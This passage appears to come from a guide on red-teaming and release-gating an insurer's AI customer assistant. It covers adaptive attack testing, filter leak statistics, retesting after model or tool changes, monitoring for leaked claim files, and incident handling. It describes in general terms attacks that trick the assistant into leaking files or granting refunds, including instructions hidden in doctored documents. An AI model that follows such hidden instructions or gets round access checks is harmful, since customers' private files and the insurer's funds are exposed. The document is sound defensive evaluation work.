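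The testers also need a good reason to try hard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its defences keep the risk of large-scale harm low. It recommends paying testers well for each success, giving them at least the resources a real attacker would have, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company. If the live system would ban an attacker's account, testers can keep working, but the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account to the testers' total time.

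In an adaptive test of the ownership check, testers would look for a way to reach the files without going through the check, or for mistakes in the records of who may see each file.

### Defences that only raise the attacker's cost

A filter can be useful even if a skilled attacker can eventually get past it, because many attackers aren't skilled or patient. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful, though limited, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Clymer and colleagues measure a defence by the hours needed to get past it, which they compare with the time attackers would be willing to spend. For example, few people will spend an hour tricking the assistant into giving them a £10 refund.

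OWASP is more sceptical, arguing that a system that takes some effort to fool mainly deters people who are playing around, because tools that automate the effort are widely available. Where the harm is severe, it expects a system to withstand determined attackers.

OWASP's view fits the insurer's claim files better. Someone might well spend ten hours looking for a former partner's address. The time per file also falls quickly if an attack is reusable. An attacker who needs ten hours to find a method and one minute to use it could collect 1,000 files at an average of 1.6 minutes each.

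Delay also gives staff a chance to notice an attack before it succeeds, because an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts leaves hundreds of blocked messages in the logs.

### A release gate

A release gate is a set of conditions that a new version must meet before customers can use it. The insurer needs three conditions, applied here to the retrained filters and the ownership check. The results for the ownership check and for legitimate requests are invented.

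| Condition | Limit | Retrained filters | Ownership check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks stay blocked | No leaks in 200 | 2 leaks: fail | No leaks: pass |
| The rate on new attacks is below the threshold | No more than 4 leaks in 200, which gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% | 11 leaks: fail | No leaks: pass |
| False blocks stay within budget | No more than 10 in 1,000 legitimate requests | 3 blocks: pass | 18 blocks: fail |

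The ownership check stops every leak but locks out some couples with old joint policies, because the records name only one of them. After staff correct the records, the insurer should test all three conditions again, since a careless correction could give someone access to the wrong file.

One to four leaks would meet the second condition, but the insurer has separately agreed to make a repair after any confirmed leak of a claim file.

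SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a summary of a conference talk, describes a similar release check for a filter that its developers keep retraining. They release a new version only if recall, the share of attacks it catches, does not drop and false blocks stay within a set limit. Real attacks are too rare to supply enough examples, so the developers use AI agents to invent new attacks and run them against the live filter. This produces so many reported failures that separating real failures from false ones is itself a problem.

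The insurer should keep the results for old and new attacks separate. If it combined them, the retrained filters' 13 leaks in 400 attacks would give a rate of 3.3%, which is below the 5% limit.

Engineers can also pass a gate by trying often enough. A version with a true leak rate of 5% has about a 2.6% chance of leaking four times or fewer in 200 attacks. If the engineers submit five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about one in eight. The insurer should therefore record every failed attempt. Once the engineers have used the new attacks to improve a version, those attacks count as old, and the next test needs fresh ones.

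### Changes that require a new test

A result applies only to the version that the testers attacked. A new test is needed whenever one of these changes:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model follows hidden instructions that the old one ignored, or refuses more honest requests | All three conditions |
| System prompt | A new instruction weakens an existing one | All three conditions, with extra attacks on the subject of the new instruction |
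| Tool or its permissions | The assistant gains a new way to reach data or money | Direct requests to the tool, and new goals for everything it can now do |
| Data source | Outsiders gain a new place to hide instructions, or the search ignores the source's access rules | Doctored documents from that source, and searches by customers who shouldn't see its files |

UK AISI also says that new tests may be needed when a model gets a longer context window (the amount of text it can read at once) or further training for a particular field. Removing data also needs a check. If the insurer withdraws a broker's access to a claim, OWASP recommends confirming that the search index and any stored copies reflect the change.

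Rerunning old attacks is more informative when the new model is less robust than the old one. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. The insurer's old attacks are therefore likely to expose problems if it moves to a cheaper, less robust model. If it moves to a more robust one, most of them may fail, but that is weak evidence that the model would resist attacks designed for it.

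A supplier may update its model without the insurer doing anything. The insurer should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. If the supplier won't agree, the insurer can run a few dozen old attacks and legitimate requests every night, which should reveal large changes.

Attackers improve even when the application stays the same. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore recommends planning regular reassessments even if the defences were good enough at launch. The insurer might run the nightly tests automatically and pay for an adaptive test twice a year.

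### What to monitor

The most useful alarm goes off whenever the lookup tool opens a file for someone who isn't entitled to it. This should never happen once the ownership check is live. The alarm needs its own copy of the access rules, because if it relied on the same code as the check, a fault in that code would make both miss the same files.

The insurer can also put some of the testers' fictional customers in the live database. No honest customer has a reason to ask about them, so staff should investigate any request that reaches a fictional customer's file.

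Reading conversations at random is a poor way to find leaks. If the retrained filters went live and 5.5% of the 100 daily attacks succeeded, there would be 5.5 leaks a day among 100,000 conversations. Staff who read 200 random conversations a day would find one leak about every three months. They should start with conversations in which the assistant opened a file and a filter came close to blocking the reply, along with any that customers complain about. A small random sample is still useful for finding problems nobody thought to look for.

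For each guardrail, the insurer should record how much it blocks and how often staff later decide that a block was wrong. Many blocks from one account in an hour may mean that someone is adapting an attack. A sudden fall in blocks could mean either that attackers have given up or that they have found a way through. If the filter still blocks the old attacks in the nightly tests, it is probably working as before, but a new kind of attack may be getting past it, so staff should read some of the conversations it allowed.

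For refunds, the payment system's records are the best evidence. The insurer can watch the total paid, the number of refunds per customer and the share of requests that staff approve. If staff suddenly approve almost everything, they may have stopped reading the requests carefully.

### Turning incidents into test cases

When staff confirm a leak, they should save the full log before changing anything. Engineers then replace the real customer's details with fictional ones and repeat the attack on a test copy of the application until they know how often it works and why.

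The testers add the original attack to the old attacks that every later version must block. They also write variations of it and divide them into two groups. Engineers can use one group to develop the fix, but the testers keep the other for the next test of new attacks. If the engineers see all the variations, the insurer will again be unable to tell whether a fix works more generally.

Wrongly blocked requests belong in the test set too. If a filter stops a daughter who has permission to manage her father's claim, her request should be added to the set's legitimate examples. Otherwise, incidents will add only attacks to the set, and engineers may keep making the filter stricter without noticing the customers it turns away.

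Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that adds new jailbreaks to its training data and updates its model and filters every 24 hours. That is too little time for a full adaptive test, so the developer would need to automate most of its pre-release checks and run the slower tests in parallel with the updates.

### When to reopen the decision

Many incidents need only a routine repair. The insurer should reconsider its original decision when something it relied on turns out to be wrong, or when the risk has grown well beyond what the claims director accepted. The signed acceptance already lapses on its expiry date, after a confirmed leak, or when the model, the tool or its permissions change. The insurer can add three more triggers:

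- Attacks become much more common. With 100 attacks a day, a success rate of 1.5% means at most 1.5 leaks a day. With 1,000 attacks, it means 15.
- A new attack succeeds against another application that uses the same model and similar tools.
- False blocks stay above the budget after engineers adjust the filter.

A trigger based on a count should allow for chance. If the insurer averages ten complaints a week about false blocks, it will receive 13 or more in about one week in five even when nothing has changed. It will receive 20 or more in only about one week in 290, so 20 is a more sensible trigger.

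How long a developer has to respond depends on how quickly the harm happens. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month to correct a rising risk because they assume that an attacker would need weeks or months to cause large-scale harm. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a jailbreak defeated all the safeguards. They acknowledge that this approach doesn't suit harm that happens much faster.

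The assistant can leak a claim file in a single reply. At 5.5 leaks a day, a month's delay would expose about 165 files. The insurer needs someone on duty who can switch off claim lookup without waiting for a meeting, and it should practise the shutdown before launch.
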